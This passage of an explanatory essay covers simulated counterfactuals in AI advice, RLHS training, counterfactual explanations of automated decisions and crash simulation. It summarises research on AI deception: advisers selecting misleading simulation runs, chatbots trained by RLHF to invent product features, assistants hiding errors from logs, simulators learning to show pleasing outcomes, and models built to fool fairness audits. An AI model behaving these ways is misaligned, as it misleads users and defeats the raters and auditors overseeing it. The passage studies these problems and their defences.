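| 1 | 31% | 75 |
| 2 | 52% | 69 |
| 5 | 84% | 63 |
| 10 | 97.5% | 60 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 56 |

With ten runs, Karin typically sees a life in job B worth about 60 points and concludes that the adviser saved her from a ten-point mistake. But the simulator's own average implies that the adviser left her five points worse off. All ten runs are genuine, and the adviser added nothing to them.

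Worse advice takes more runs to hide. To have a 95% chance of making job B look worse than job A, the adviser needs nine runs if job A is half a standard deviation below job B's average, 18 if it is one standard deviation below, 131 if it is two, and about 2,200 if it is three. Needing more runs protects Karin only if runs are hard to produce. When a person had to write or film each account, nobody would have made 2,200 of them to defend one recommendation, but a program can generate that many overnight.

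If the adviser learned to select runs this way during training, without anyone intending it, the result is closer to what Armstrong calls a marketing world than to what he calls a siren world.

### What stops selection and what does not

Checking each run for realism does almost nothing to prevent this, because the individual runs have no faults to find. Suppose an expert rejects any run more than two standard deviations from the average, because lives that good or that bad are hard to believe. The adviser then shows Karin the worst run that passed. With ten runs, the chance that job B looks worse falls from 97.5% to 96.5%. A stricter expert, who rejects everything more than one standard deviation from the average, throws out nearly a third of honest runs, and the chance is still 80%. The adviser can raise it back to 96% by making twenty runs instead of ten.

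Limiting the number of runs is the closest equivalent to Armstrong's weaker search. It helps, but even an adviser with two runs to choose from can make job B look worse 52% of the time.

Disclosing all the runs works much better. If Karin sees all ten, on average only about three will make job B look worse than job A. She can also take their average, which has a standard deviation of 1/√10, or about 0.32, and a 5.7% chance of falling below −0.5. With 100 runs, that chance is about one in 3.5 million.

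She would need to be sure she had all the runs. An adviser could make 100 runs, of which about 31 would show job B as worse, then hand over ten of those and call them the complete set. Disclosure therefore needs either a record the adviser cannot edit, such as a log kept by an outside party, or a number of runs both sides agree on beforehand.

Most people won't read a hundred accounts of a life they didn't have, so the adviser could report just the average. This is as reliable as full disclosure if the adviser doesn't choose which runs to include. But if the adviser makes ten batches of ten runs and reports only the batch with the lowest average, job B looks worse 44% of the time, compared with 5.7% for a single batch. Larger batches make this impractical, because the adviser would have to go through millions of batches of 100 to find one with a low enough average. An average also leaves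 out the spread, which Karin might care about if job B carried a small risk of disaster.

Even knowing only the number of runs and how the adviser chose between them would help Karin. The worst of ten runs is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. If she knew she was seeing the worst of ten, and knew the usual spread, she could add about 15 points to what she saw. Job B would then wrongly look worse 19% of the time, less often than with a single unselected run.

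Karin could also choose the random seeds herself. A seed is a number that determines all the random draws in a program, so the same program with the same seed and inputs should produce the same run. If Karin picks one seed, the adviser has nothing to select from, and the chance that job B looks worse goes back to 31%. If she picks ten seeds and averages the results, the chance falls to 5.7%. She doesn't have to trust the adviser's log, because anyone with access to the program can rerun her seeds and compare the results.

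The company must fix the program before it learns her seeds. Otherwise, an engineer could keep making harmless-looking changes until her seed gave a gloomy result. If each change works like a new random draw, trying ten versions brings the chance of getting at least one gloomy result back to 97.5%.

| What Karin sees | Chance that job B looks worse than job A |
|---|---|
| The worst of ten runs | 97.5% |
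| The worst of ten runs that passes a realism check (two standard deviations) | 96.5% |
| The lowest of ten averages, each from ten runs | 44% |
| One run from a seed she chose | 31% |
| The worst of ten, corrected for selection | 19% |
| The average of all ten runs, or of ten seeds she chose | 5.7% |

All these figures assume that the runs are independent and come from a single simulator whose average is right. Disclosure, averages and seeds protect Karin from selection among that simulator's runs, but a company could still test several simulators that fit the data equally well and keep the one that makes job B look worst. It could also choose the settings, much as the maker of a crash simulation can choose which driver to compare an automated car with. Job B would then look worse than it should even if Karin picked every seed and read every run.

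## Showing raters simulated outcomes during training

Simulations could also help before Karin asks her question, while the company is still training the adviser. In ordinary RLHF, a rater scores an answer before anyone has acted on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this teaches AI models to raise people's hopes. Their alternative, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), shows raters a simulated outcome before they score the answer.

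### Why scoring on the spot rewards optimism

In one example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and can learn the features of a shop's three televisions only by asking its chatbot, which can look them up. None of the three has 8K. A chatbot trained with ordinary RLHF claimed that two did, whereas one trained with RLHS told the customer that none did.

A customer who hears the chatbot's false claim is pleased with the service and rates it highly, then finds out the truth at home. The rating partly reflects how the customer expects the advice to turn out, and that expectation is based on what the chatbot has just said. Training makes highly rated answers more likely, so it makes the false claim more likely too. Liang and colleagues call the resulting behaviour "positive illusion", which means inventing or exaggerating good points and leaving out or playing down bad ones.

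If Karin had rated her adviser on the day she chose job A, a glowing description of the insurer would have earned a high score whatever the job was really like.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

An earlier paper, *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), presents a theory of raters who can't see everything a model has already done. It describes a hypothetical assistant that installs software for a user who sees only a log. The assistant can run the installation so that error messages don't appear in the log. If the log shows nothing, the user can't tell whether the installation failed or the assistant never attempted it.

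Suppose, with invented numbers, that the installation works half the time. A success is worth 6 points to the user, a failure with an error message is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −5 because it takes longer to fix. Installing openly is then worth 1 point on average, and hiding errors is worth half a point. But the user can only score the log. If the user thinks a silent log means a hidden failure with probability *p*, and otherwise means that the assistant did nothing, which is worth 0, then a silent log looks worth −5*p*. Hiding errors therefore looks worth 3 − 2.5*p* on average. That is more than 1 whenever *p* is below 0.8, so RLHF will teach the assistant to hide errors unless the user is very suspicious. Lang and colleagues derived a similar threshold for their version of the example, and the agents they trained changed their behaviour exactly where the theory predicted.

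In what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, an assistant looks better than the best possible assistant would, and people overestimate its results more. The opposite problem is overjustification, where an assistant gives up real value to stop people underestimating it. They compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting on last week's work, which leaves the adviser better informed but leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

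They proved that when what people see is fully determined by what happened, at least one of these problems must occur if RLHF prefers a worse way of behaving to the best one. The worse behaviour looks better than the best behaviour, so the gap between how it looks and how good it is must be larger than for the best behaviour. People must therefore overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both.

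Training can correct for what raters cannot see if someone knows what they believe when they see a silent log. In four small tests with a simulated human, this correction produced the best behaviour in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those results to luck. In the fourth, the ratings were consistent with more than one account of what the human wanted, so the assistant kept hiding errors.

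Lang and colleagues assume that an AI system affects what people see only through what it does in the world. They mention a system that manages someone's savings and falsely assures them that their money is growing, but their theory doesn't cover such cases. These cases matter most for Karin, because an adviser that shows her her life in job B is also telling her about outcomes she can't see for herself.

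### Rating after a simulated outcome

Liang and colleagues are concerned that raters give feedback before they can see how things turn out. A 2024 workshop version of *RLHS* discussed delaying the feedback. But that is slow, and it is hard to justify letting people buy the wrong television or take the wrong job so that a company can collect better ratings. RLHS instead simulates what would happen during the wait.

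Each round of RLHS begins with a conversation between the assistant and a user, who may be a person or another AI model. The user then makes a decision, such as buying a particular television, and a world model simulates what follows, for example whether the television has 8K. The rater sees both the conversation and the simulated outcome before giving feedback, and training rewards the assistant based on that feedback.

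The difference from ordinary RLHF can be written in symbols. Let *s* be the facts that determine how a decision turns out, and let *z* be the user's state of mind after the conversation. EU(*s*, *z*) is the average benefit to the user if the facts are *s* and the user acts on *z*. The *foresight value* weights each possible set of facts by how likely the user thinks it is, *b*(*s* | *z*):

*V*<sub>foresight</sub> = Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *b*(*s* | *z*) · EU(*s*, *z*)

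The *hindsight value* replaces the user's beliefs with the probabilities *P*<sub>W</sub>(*s* | *w*) that the world model gives, where *w* is the world model's internal state:

*V*<sub>hindsight</sub> = Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *P*<sub>W</sub>(*s* | *w*) · EU(*s*, *z*)

In both formulas, *z* affects what the user does. In the foresight value only, it also affects how well the user expects each choice to turn out, which gives the assistant a reason to exaggerate how good the outcomes will be.

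Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to the customer, an unsuitable one is worth −1, and leaving the shop without one is worth 0. If a false claim leaves the customer 90% sure that television A has 8K, buying it has a foresight value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. After an honest answer, the customer leaves without a television, which is worth 0, so ordinary RLHF rewards the lie. An accurate simulator shows that television A lacks 8K, so the lie has a hindsight value of −1 and the honest answer is rated higher.

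A simulation has to stop somewhere, and Liang and colleagues calculated how much error this can cause when comparing two answers. If the simulation stops after *N* steps, the error is at most *γ*<sup>*N*+1</sup>(*r*<sub>max</sub> − *r*<sub>min</sub>)/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is how much each step counts relative to the one before, and *r*<sub>max</sub> and *r*<sub>min</sub> are the highest and lowest possible scores for a single step. Suppose each month in a job scores between 0 and 1 and counts 90% as much as the month before, so a job can score at most 10 in total. Stopping after 20 months could change the comparison by up to about 1.1, and stopping after 50 months by up to about 0.05. This calculation assumes that the outcomes shown are correct.

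### Why an inaccurate simulator can still help

Liang and colleagues also claim that RLHS works when the outcomes come from the AI's own world model. This may seem surprising, since the system under evaluation supplies some of the evidence. They kept the claim in the abstract when they published the paper in the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference in July 2026.

The claim requires the simulation to be independent of the output that the rater is judging. The simulation can depend on the user's decision, because buying a different television leads to a different outcome. But for any given television, the simulated outcome must be the same whatever the chatbot said about it. Liang and colleagues suggest ensuring this by leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. The chatbot can then still persuade the customer to buy television A, but a false claim that A has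 8K won't affect the simulated outcome of buying it.

Under this condition, even a crude simulator can be useful. If it wrongly gives television A a 40% chance of having 8K, the lie has a hindsight value of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, which is still lower than the honest answer's value. But if the simulator puts the chance above 50%, training rewards the lie again.

Independence removes the assistant's reason to distort the simulation, but the assistant can still benefit from existing errors by learning to steer customers towards whatever the simulator overrates. This problem gets worse as the number of options grows. If Karin had ten equally good job offers and the simulator's errors followed a bell curve, the job it ranked highest would on average look 1.54 standard deviations better than it was. The worst of ten honest runs is misleading for the same reason.

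### What the experiments found

Liang and colleagues built three test settings, in which chatbots advised people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each case had three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see the features but the customer couldn't, and in some cases a feature was listed as unspecified. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, both small by current standards. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers, simulated the outcomes and rated the service. In each setting, it made 10,000 comparisons for training, each time comparing conversations from two shops and choosing the better service.

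The researchers also measured *true utility*, using the real features. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought something unsuitable scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying twice as much as necessary scored 0.5.

When raters gave their ratings on the spot, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. Trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, Llama-2-7B ended with an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 and a true utility of −0.71, which means customers would have done better to leave the shop without speaking to it. Simulated hindsight lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised true utility to 0.18. The pattern was similar for restaurants and courses.

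The researchers then replaced the large simulator with the assistant's own model, Llama-2-7B. It simulated outcomes less accurately, but true utility still reached 0.12, with satisfaction at 0.49. This supports the claim that a poor simulator can be enough. The experiment doesn't test what happens when a simulator gains from approval, because the researchers collected the comparisons before they fine-tuned the assistant, so nothing it learned from the ratings could change the simulations.

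Liang and colleagues recruited 200 human participants for the shopping task. Half used a version of Llama-3-8B trained with ordinary RLHF, and half used one trained with RLHS. Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service out of 5. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and they could keep or return it. Everyone then gave a second rating. The regret rate measures how often people wanted to return what they had bought.

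| Measure | Ordinary RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating on the spot (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Buyers' immediate ratings of the two chatbots were similar, so a company that looked only at those ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the RLHS chatbot, the better of the two. Once buyers knew what they had bought, the average rating for the RLHF chatbot fell by more than a point, while the rating for the RLHS chatbot stayed about the same. Immediate ratings were significantly correlated with true utility for the RLHS chatbot (p = 0.0005) but not for the RLHF chatbot (p = 0.47).

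The difference in true utility is large, but the evidence for it is narrower than the reported p-value of 4 × 10<sup>−8</sup> suggests. One gets that figure by treating all 200 people as independent, but they were spread over only ten shopping scenarios, and the chatbots' answers in each had been prepared in advance. The RLHS chatbot did consistently better across the scenarios, so the result is unlikely to be luck, but ten scenarios from one kind of shop are weak evidence about other kinds of advice.

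There is some evidence that the effects reach beyond shopping. On a set of tests for false or invented statements, the original Llama-3-8B had an average accuracy of 0.44. After training only on shopping, it scored 0.43 with ordinary RLHF and 0.50 with RLHS. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, looked more closely at the harm from ordinary RLHF. Its title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for statements made without regard to whether they are true. The researchers found that RLHF made this behavior significantly worse across the shopping task, a set of political questions and 2,400 new scenarios.

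One of the forms they studied was paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. A fact-checker who reads only the conversation could miss it, since every sentence may be correct, but a simulated outcome could expose it by showing the customer going home with the wrong television.

### What the raters never saw

The simulations in RLHS cover only the path the customer took. If the chatbot talks someone into a bad purchase, the simulation shows that purchase. But if the chatbot wrongly says that no television has 8K and the customer leaves, the simulation has no outcome to show. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no new information before giving their second rating, so they could not mark the chatbot down for a missed opportunity.

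This gives an assistant an incentive to be too discouraging. A chatbot that talked everyone out of buying would have a true utility of 0, better than the RLHF chatbot's −0.16. The RLHS chatbot scored above 0, so it can't have improved only by discouraging people. Still, its ratings would not have dropped if it had discouraged some customers who could have found what they wanted.

Buyers, too, could miss that a better option existed. In another example, two televisions have 8K, one at $1,860 and the other at $1,438. Someone who buys the more expensive one has a true utility of 0.77, because the cheaper one meets the same requirement. But the buyer learns only that the television has 8K, and so has no reason to complain. Regret in the human study therefore measured dissatisfaction with the purchase itself, not how much better the best alternative would have been.

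Liang and colleagues also tried oracle hindsight, which gives the rater full information about the outcome instead of only part of it. This brought satisfaction and true utility closer together than partial hindsight did. A shop can supply full information because it has the features of every television on file. For Karin, partial hindsight would cover her two years at the insurer but not job B.

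Participants in the human study also learned true facts about the products, so the study shows that people value an assistant trained with RLHS once they know the truth, but not how they would rate an assistant after seeing a simulator's guess. An AI model did the rating during training, and people may respond differently than the model to a vivid account of an outcome that never happened.

Liang and colleagues checked how closely the simulated customers matched real ones. They asked 30 people about each of ten scenarios and compared the majority's choice of shop with the model's. The two agreed in all ten, and the model's actions matched people's 95% of the time. These results are encouraging, but ten agreements out of ten would not be surprising even if the true rate of agreement were only about 75%. The check also did not test reactions to simulated outcomes.

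The shopping task is easy to simulate, because anyone can look up whether a television has 8K, and the answer doesn't depend on who buys it. It is much harder to simulate how Karin would have got on with a manager she never met. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query may not be enough for complex processes with several stages, and suggest simulations that adapt to the user and the situation.

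### When the simulator also learns from approval

Liang and colleagues expect RLHS to improve as world models become more capable, and they say those models need not be aligned with people's goals. Using an unaligned simulator is only safe if it has nothing to gain from the ratings. Leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt makes each simulation independent of the answer it accompanies, but training can still make the simulations depend on raters' approval.

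Suppose the assistant and the simulator are the same model, and the company keeps updating it on new ratings. Raters give higher scores after pleasant outcomes, so the model's simulations may gradually become more pleasant. Eventually it might put the chance that television A has 8K at 90%. The lie then scores 0.8 again, as it did when the rater relied on the customer's own expectations. The simulator has never seen the conversation, so the company can truthfully say that it followed the instructions. The rater is worse off than before in one respect, because she thinks she has seen how things turned out.

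The same could happen to Karin's adviser. An accurate simulator would show 70 after job A and 85 after job B, and training would push the adviser towards recommending B. A simulator that had learned to show outcomes that raters like might show 95 after either. The ratings would then not indicate which job was better, and the adviser could raise them only by making its recommendation sound more appealing. A company that tried several fixed simulators and kept the one with the highest hindsight ratings could have the same problem without training any of them.

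Developers already train simulators on an evaluator's scores. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) describes a way to train language models to simulate people, using scores and written comments on qualities such as believability and adherence to social norms. This is a reasonable way to make a simulated person more convincing. The evaluator in that paper isn't judging anyone's advice. But a believable simulated customer can still be happy with a television that a real customer would have returned.

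In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) note a growing body of work suggesting that simulated users are a promising way to optimize language models. Their paper is about the misalignment that emerges when models compete for audiences, so even a simulated audience's approval needs monitoring.

Comparing simulations with what real people did is safer. Mehri and colleagues correct their simulated users against recorded conversations, and they collect the corrections from several simulators, each built on a different model. This makes it harder to mistake one model's quirks for facts about the user. A company using RLHS could similarly choose its simulator for accuracy on recorded outcomes and commit to that choice before collecting any ratings.

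A developer can sometimes do without a simulator. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) trains AI agents with a teacher that reassesses each action after seeing what it led to. An agent that works with software gets this feedback almost at once, but Karin's adviser would have to wait two years. Even real feedback shows only what the chosen action did, not what the agent should have done instead.

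A mixture of ratings may be more practical. Lang and colleagues mention combining a few expensive ratings from people who see everything with many cheap ones from people who see only part. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) use feedback of uneven quality by labelling each training example, in ordinary language, with how faithful its feedback is, and then telling the finished model that a high-quality monitor is evaluating it. A company could apply this to RLHS by labelling each rating as based on real or simulated outcomes. The company would have to label the ratings honestly, and someone would need to know how good the simulations were.

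Real outcomes can eventually expose a simulator that overstates how well the path taken will go, but not one that understates how well the path not taken would have gone. The independence condition suggests one test. The company could ask for an account of job B twice, using the same random seeds, once after the adviser has recommended the job and once after the adviser has warned against it. If the accounts differ, the simulator is responding to the advice. But the test would miss a simulator that understated prospects at small engineering firms equally in both cases, as well as the adviser that had learned to send everyone to large insurers.

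## Explaining automated decisions by what would have changed them

Anyone with access to a computer program can run it again with different inputs, so some claims about paths not taken can be tested, even though nobody can rerun Karin's life with job B in it. Suppose Karin applies for a loan and the lender's software rejects her application. The lender tells her that the software would have approved it if her income had been £5,000 higher. This is a counterfactual explanation, which explains an automated decision by describing a change to the input that would have reversed it.

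In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed that organisations give counterfactual explanations to anyone who asks. They argued that the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gave people no binding right to an explanation of an automated decision. Even with such a right, most applicants would learn little from being told how millions of numbers inside a model interact, and companies would not want to reveal trade secrets. A counterfactual explanation largely avoids both problems because it mentions only a few inputs and the result. The three wanted it to help people understand a decision, contest it, or work out what to change before applying again.

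### The smallest change that works

Many changes would have got Karin her loan, including an income of a million pounds. Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest. Let *x* be her application, *x*′ an altered version of it, *f*(*x*′) the model's score for the altered version, and *y*′ the score she needs. The search looks for the *x*′ that minimizes

*λ*(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

The first term penalizes missing the required score, and the second penalizes distance from the real application. *λ* weights the first term, and the search raises *λ* until the altered application scores close enough to *y*′.

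To measure distance, they suggest dividing the change in each item by how much that item usually varies, then adding up the results:

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> |*x*<sub>*k*</sub> − *x*′<sub>*k*</sub>| / MAD<sub>*k*</sub>

MAD<sub>*k*</sub> is the median absolute deviation of item *k*. Half of all applicants are within that distance of the median. A change of £1,000 therefore counts for less on an item where applicants differ widely.

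Suppose the lender's model calculates Karin's score by subtracting twice her debts from her income, both in thousands of pounds, and approves any application that scores at least 25. She earns £40,000 and owes £10,000, so she scores 20. The median absolute deviation is £10,000 for income and £4,000 for debt.

| Change to Karin's application | New score | Distance in pounds | Weighted distance |
|---|---|---|---|
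| Income £5,000 higher | 45 − 20 = 25 | 5,000 | 0.50 |
| Debts £2,500 lower | 40 − 15 = 25 | 2,500 | 0.63 |
| Income £2,500 higher and debts £1,250 lower | 42.5 − 17.5 = 25 | 3,750 | 0.56 |

The income change is the smallest on the weighted measure and the debt change is the smallest in pounds, so the lender could defend reporting either.

Suppose that Karin had already repaid £2,500 and the lender's records were out of date. If the lender told her about the debt, she would spot the mistake and contest the decision, whereas an explanation about her income might lead her to look for a better-paid job instead. Both explanations are true, so checking the one she received would not reveal that the lender had picked the more convenient one. Presenting only the worst of ten honest runs is the same kind of selection.

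Wachter and colleagues trained a small model to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. They then asked what changes would have given each student an average prediction, and found that the answer depended heavily on the distance measure. One student had a grade average of 3.7, an exam score of 48 and an above-average prediction. When they measured distance by adding up the squared changes, the answer for this student included an impossible grade average of −1.6. The weighted measure left the student's grades unchanged and lowered the exam score to 32.4.

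For both Black students among the five examples, the changes that would have altered the model's prediction included being white, which is evidence that its predictions for them depended on race. But an explanation that doesn't mention race isn't evidence that race was irrelevant, because explanations cover only some of the inputs that mattered. A lender whose model marked Karin down for being a woman could still truthfully give her an explanation that mentions only her income.

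### What running the model again can settle

Anyone with access to the lender's model can change the income on Karin's application to £45,000, leave the rest as it was, and see whether the software approves it. Data about people's lives cannot generally settle what would have happened to one person, but the proof of this does not apply to systems with no hidden randomness, such as a fixed scoring program. Everything that determined the first decision is in the program or the application, so a second run can keep all of it the same except her income.

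The test requires the version of the model that made the decision. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend producing the explanation when the decision is made or archiving the model. They also suggest letting applicants or independent auditors query the model.

A successful test shows that the software would have approved the altered application, but not that Karin would have got the loan if she had earned £5,000 more. Suppose the model also deducts five points from anyone who has been in their job for less than a year. If she could have earned £45,000 only by changing jobs, she would have scored 20 again. An auditor could test that version too, but no run of the model can show whether the insurer would have given her a raise if she had asked, or whether she would have repaid the loan. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations describe the model rather than the world,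 and that advice to earn more can fail if the higher income comes with a change of career.

The lender might also change its model before Karin applies again. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could agree by contract to approve an applicant who meets the stated terms within a set period, which would give Karin a promise she could enforce.

### Who decides which alternative is nearest

Kasirzadeh and Smart object that there is often no neutral way to decide which alternative is nearest to what happened. One of their examples is the claim that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. Most people would accept this, even though a world where he pressed the button and it failed seems much more like ours, since a nuclear holocaust would have changed all of later history.

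Kasirzadeh and Smart are most concerned about social categories. They imagine that an algorithm rejects a mortgage application from a woman named Nora, and she is told that she would have got the loan if she had not been Latina. Assessing this explanation means imagining a Nora who is the same in every other way. Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that this treats race as a biological attribute that can be swapped without affecting anything else about her. Many scholars think race is instead the product of history and political power, and on that view it is unclear which facts about Nora should stay the same.

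Wachter and colleagues partly anticipated this problem. They did not claim that one measure of closeness was right for every case, and recommended giving people several explanations, each based on a different nearby alternative. Karin would then hear about both her income and her debts, but the lender would still decide which explanations to include.

A stronger reply is that some of these tests do not require anyone to imagine a different Nora. If the application form has a box for race, an auditor can change the entry and run the model again. This shows whether the model responds to the entry, however race is defined. But the reply fails if the model uses postcodes. A postcode can reveal a lot about race, so the auditor would have to decide where Nora would have lived if she had not been Latina. Kasirzadeh and Smart's objection then applies in full. They recommend that designers state what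 they take race to be, which facts they keep the same, and why. This would at least give Nora something specific to dispute.

### Models trained to pass an audit

Even if everyone agrees how to measure distance, the model's owner can make the search for the smallest change fail. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical owner who wants to favour one group and an auditor who checks whether both groups need equally large changes to get a good result.

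Many search methods start from a person's real data and keep making small changes that improve the result, stopping when no small change helps. They can therefore settle on an answer far from the real data and miss a closer one that they would have found from a slightly different starting point. Slack and colleagues trained models to exploit this weakness. They first found a small shift in the data that would bring members of the favoured group close to a good result. They then trained the model so that searches from the real data gave both groups similarly demanding advice, while searches from the shifted data gave the favoured group much easier advice. In one example, men and women received similar advice about getting a loan until the owner changed a man's age by half a year.

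The effect was largest for a model that used 99 characteristics of American communities to predict violent crime. With Wachter and colleagues' method, the average change needed for a low-risk prediction was 35.7 for mostly Black communities and 35.3 for others, so an auditor would have seen almost no difference. After the shift, the average for the other communities fell to 1.8. The model was 80.9% accurate, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary model, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed the manipulation.

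With three other search methods, the shift made the changes 2.3 to 4.5 times smaller. On German credit data with seven numerical features, it roughly halved their size. The German results are less reliable because some of the reported gaps between the groups do not match the groups' reported averages.

Running the model again would not expose this trick, because the demanding changes do lead to a better prediction, even though smaller ones would too. Because the shift is tiny, the smaller changes were available to the favoured group from the start, but the search missed them. An auditor can confirm with one run that a change works, but needs a thorough search to be confident that no smaller change would. Finding one smaller change that works is enough to prove the explanation wrong.

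Slack and colleagues also tested defences. Adding random noise to the search's starting point reduced the advantage from about twentyfold to 1.2-fold, but accuracy fell to 75.3%. Letting the search change fewer characteristics also helped. So did using a smaller model, though this lowered accuracy from 80% to 72%. Wachter and colleagues had started their searches from several random points and kept the best result, which makes a nearby solution harder to miss.

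Slack and colleagues assumed that the owner knew the auditor's method, and they tried the attack only on neural networks. They called for search methods guaranteed to find the best answer. Such a guarantee would stop this attack, but the lender could still choose a convenient measure of distance. More recently, researchers have studied language models that give counterfactual explanations of their own decisions. A language model can write such an explanation without searching at all.

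### When a language model explains itself

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) describes a trade-off in the counterfactual explanations that language models give for their own decisions. An explanation is valid if the change it describes would reverse the decision, and minimal if no smaller change would reverse it. The models tended to give explanations that were valid but trivial. If a language model had refused Karin's loan, it might tell her that it would have approved the loan if her income were £200,000, which is true but useless. If it told her that £41,000 would be enough, and still refused when she reapplied with that income, it would have misled her.

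To find the smallest change, a model would have to predict its own answers to altered applications. The models in the study did not do this unprompted, and telling them to do it did not significantly improve the results. A lender would do better to run the model on the altered applications.

Even an unreliable explanation might help people predict what a model will do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested this with 28 volunteers and GPT-4, a model from 2023. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer an altered version of the question. They made each prediction before seeing GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, and again after seeing it.

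The explanations raised accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, when guessing would give about 50%. That is about 15 more correct answers out of 700 (100 predictions for each of seven kinds of altered question), which could easily be chance. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, though some of that increase may have come from seeing the questions a second time. Still, people became much more confident while their predictions barely improved, so confidence would be a poor measure of how much an explanation had taught them.

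Some explanations made participants worse at predicting the model's answers. For example, one of GPT-4's explanations compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this as a sign of how it would answer a question about police officers. Hong and Roth cite this as an explanation that is persuasive but does not show what determines the model's answer.

AI models given the same prediction task gained much more from the explanations than people did. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. Part of this gain may have come from answering more often, because the models could also respond that there was too little information to make a prediction. On the questions that people also answered, an AI model agreed with them only about 60% of the time. Developers therefore cannot assume that an explanation will help people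 as much as it helps an AI model.

### Rewarding explanations that predict the model

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained language models to give more informative accounts of their reasoning. A chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, may leave out what determined the answer. For example, a model may choose an answer because the prompt mentions that a Stanford professor favours it, then give other reasons.

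Their method runs the model on a question twice, once with a cue like this and once without. A second AI model, the simulator, reads the reasoning from the first run and predicts the answer in the second. If the prediction is wrong, the original model rewrites its reasoning, up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the successful reasoning more likely and the misleading reasoning less likely.

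Hase and Potts combined two measures into one score: how often the simulator detected a cue that had changed the answer, and how often it correctly ruled out one that had not. A simulator that always attributed the answer to the cue, or never did, would score zero. Training raised the score of the model gpt-oss-120b by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. On one set, about whether one sentence follows from another, the detection rate rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

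The method trains a model to disclose influences such as a user's opinion, but not to resist them. In one example, a woman asked whether it was wrong to eat a doughnut her husband had been saving, and mentioned that she thought it wasn't. Before training, the model's output agreed with her and contained no acknowledgment that her opinion had influenced it. After training, the output still agreed, but the reasoning included a statement that the answer was being adjusted to fit her view.

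Training on raters' approval can teach a simulator to show pleasant outcomes. Here, training compares the prediction with the answer the model actually gives, so the model gets no reward for convincing reasoning that leads to a wrong prediction.

The gains were narrow, however. When Hase and Potts used more general changes, such as asking which item was the least instead of the most, the simulator's accuracy improved by only about two points. On two of the four sets, it improved because the model's answers had become more predictable, not because its reasoning was more informative. For another model, Qwen3-235B, training raised the score from 34 to 72 for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53 to 57 for cues against one. Learning to disclose cues did not help with the general changes either. Hase and Potts acknowledge that their cues were somewhat artificial. Because an AI model made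 the predictions, the results do not show how much people would learn from the improved reasoning.

Karin could use a similar test on her adviser. Suppose its instructions mention that the insurer pays the company a commission for each person who takes a job there. An auditor could delete that line, ask Karin's question again, and see whether the adviser still recommends job A. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the auditor would have to ask the question many times with and without the line, or use the same random seeds for both. If the recommendation changed, Karin would know that the commission had influenced her advice, though she still would not know how job B would have gone. But if the company had trained the adviser to favour the insurer, there would be no line to delete, and the auditor would need a version of the adviser without that training.

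## Simulated road crashes as evidence

A road crash is harder to simulate reliably than Karin's loan decision, but easier than her career. Nobody can rerun a crash with one thing changed, as an auditor can rerun a scoring program. But much of what happens in the last few seconds depends on speed, distance and grip, and engineers can measure how a similar car brakes on the same street. People's behavior is harder to reproduce. Anyone who simulates a different driver must first decide how that driver would have been driving before the danger appeared.

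### From camera footage to a slower car

Gerstenberg's idea of rerunning a collision with a slower driver is part of a larger proposal. *Anticipating the risks and benefits of counterfactual world simulation models*, which Kirfel, MacCoun and colleagues presented in 2023, describes an AI system that would turn evidence about an accident into a moving 3D model, then show how the accident could have gone differently. No single system could do both at the time. They published a journal version, *When AI meets counterfactuals*, in 2025.

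In their example, a car hits a pedestrian at a busy junction and a security camera records the last few seconds. The first stage is to collect evidence, which could include other footage, sound recordings, police reports and witness statements, such as one from someone who thinks the driver was speeding because the wheels screeched. In the second stage, reconstruction, the system uses this evidence to build a 3D model of what happened and to estimate things nobody measured at the time, for instance that the car was travelling at 40 mph. The third stage, counterfactual simulation, changes one thing and runs the scene forward. The car might approach at 25 mph, or the pedestrian might look towards it before stepping out.

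In terms of Pearl's procedure, reconstruction is the abduction step, and the counterfactual simulation covers action and prediction.

### What held-out footage can check

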